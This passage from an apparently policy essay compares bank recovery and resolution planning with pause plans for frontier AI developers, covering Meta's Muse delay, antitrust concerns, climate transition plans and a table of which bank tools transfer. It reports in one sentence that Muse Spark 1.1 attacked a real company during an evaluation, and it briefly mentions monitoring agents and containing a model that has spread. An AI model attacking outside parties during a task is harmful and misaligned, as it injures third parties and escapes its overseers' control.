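Zuckerberg thinks developers can slow down without an agreement. He says Meta delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security, without asking its rivals to wait. He believes that liability and the loss of customers already penalise a company that carries on with an unsafe model. Sacks told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to slow down. President Trump mainly objects that a slowdown would help China. He also considers the government's existing criminal and regulatory powers over AI companies sufficient, according to NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware': Trump Blasts AI Critics, Dismisses Anthropic CEO's Call For Slowdown*.

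Meta's delay is good evidence that a company can wait for months and stay competitive. Its Muse models had reached the frontier by October, according to *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026). But Forlini takes Meta's position as a sign that a coordinated slowdown will fail, because one company can defeat it by refusing to take part. Both conclusions may be right, since a company may be able to stay competitive despite a delay that improves its own product, and still gain by racing ahead while its rivals pause.

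Zuckerberg's position also has weaknesses. Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg* reports that he cited an August article warning that delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage US leadership. If so, it is odd that a delay of several months did Meta so little harm. The same report says that Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real company during an evaluation, so Meta's precautions had not prevented the kind of incident that worried Amodei.

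Any agreement among developers also raises an antitrust problem. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. Amodei wants an antitrust waiver, while Altman says OpenAI need not wait for one, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Hanley and Rao's *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established companies from newcomers. Supervised plans would largely avoid the antitrust problem. Bank regulators deal with each bank separately, so the banks do not have to agree with one another.

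Competition is a weaker argument against writing a pause plan than against using one, because a developer could write and rehearse its plan without falling behind. Banks also hesitate to use their plans, as Credit Suisse did when it refused to borrow from the central bank for fear of looking weak. Competition is therefore mainly an argument against a trigger that would automatically stop one company while its rivals continued.

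### Climate plans as a second transfer

Regulators have already adapted recovery planning to climate risk. The EU's 2024 revision of its bank rules requires banks to plan for the risks of moving to a low-carbon economy. Smoleńska and colleagues compared these transition plans with recovery plans.

Much of the method stayed the same. The bank still writes the plan, tests it against scenarios and updates it, and supervisors can still demand changes. The differences are more useful to anyone planning to apply the method in another field.

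| | Recovery plan | Climate transition plan |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | Specific triggers | Guides decisions over the long term, because the basic trigger has already occurred |
| Scenarios | Developed by supervisors | Based on science and paths of technological change |
| Supervisors' test | Credibility | Robustness |
| What supervisors can require | Removal of serious weaknesses | Changes to strategy and stronger targets |
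| Publication | Confidential | Partly public |

The most important change is that there is no longer a specific trigger. Some of an AI developer's duties don't have one either. The developer has to guard its weights and monitor its agents every day, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold, so a law that made these duties depend on a trigger would start them too late.

The climate version is less useful for planning how to close a developer. Smoleńska and colleagues modelled it on recovery plans because a bank going through the climate transition stays in business, and they drew on resolution mainly for lessons about cooperation between countries. Extending bank planning to climate was also easier than extending it to AI would be, because the banks were the same and their supervisors already had legal powers over them.

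Some researchers warn against repeating the complexity of bank planning, arguing that dividing the work among many authorities obscured who was responsible and kept supervisors from intervening forcefully in recovery plans. AI developers could face the same problem if California, New York, several federal agencies and the EU each required a different plan.

The researchers overstate the benefits of recovery and resolution rules when they suggest that the rules helped prevent widespread panic after the bank failures of 2023. US officials had to guarantee every deposit at two banks, and Swiss officials supported a sale with emergency loans and a state guarantee. The climate plans are also too new to show whether the method works outside its original purpose.

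### What transfers and what does not

AI developers can use the parts of bank planning that make a company organised and well informed as they are. The parts that depend on financial measures or on existing bank authorities need to be redesigned. The parts that work only by moving money do not transfer to an emergency involving a dangerous model.

| Part of bank planning | Transfers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
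| Records of staff, suppliers, contracts and subsidiaries | As it is | A developer depends on these as much as a bank does |
| Data room filled before the crisis | As it is | Officials and buyers need facts quickly in any industry |
| Drills under an unfamiliar scenario | As it is | They test people and systems, whatever the danger |
| Prompt notice and a recorded decision after a breach | As it is | They cost a developer little competitive ground |
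| Recovery indicators | After redesign | No accounting figure measures danger, so triggers need events and tests run by outsiders |
| Critical functions | After redesign | Customers may need a substitute because the model has to stop |
| Money reserved for a failure | After redesign | It can pay for an orderly closure but cannot undo harm |
| Resolution authority | After redesign | Withdrawing a model and running an insolvent developer require different powers |
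| Review every two or three years | After redesign | Some parts of the plan change with every new model |
| Sale to a stronger rival | After redesign | The buyer must be able to keep the weights secure |
| Bail-in and single point of entry | No | They restore solvency, which does not make a model safer |
| Deposit insurance | No | It calms depositors by promising them money, but people in danger from a model need it to stop |
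| Lender of last resort | No, except in an insolvency | Cash cannot contain a model that has spread |

The comparison is hardest to judge for bail-in, which turns a failing bank's debt into shares so that the bank can keep operating. A developer that ran out of money could already do this under Chapter 11. Banks need a faster version because depositors can empty a bank within days, long before a judge could approve a reorganisation. A developer's customers might leave quickly too, but they have no deposits to withdraw. Ordinary bankruptcy would probably be fast enough if the developer had set aside protected money for security and customer service beforehand.
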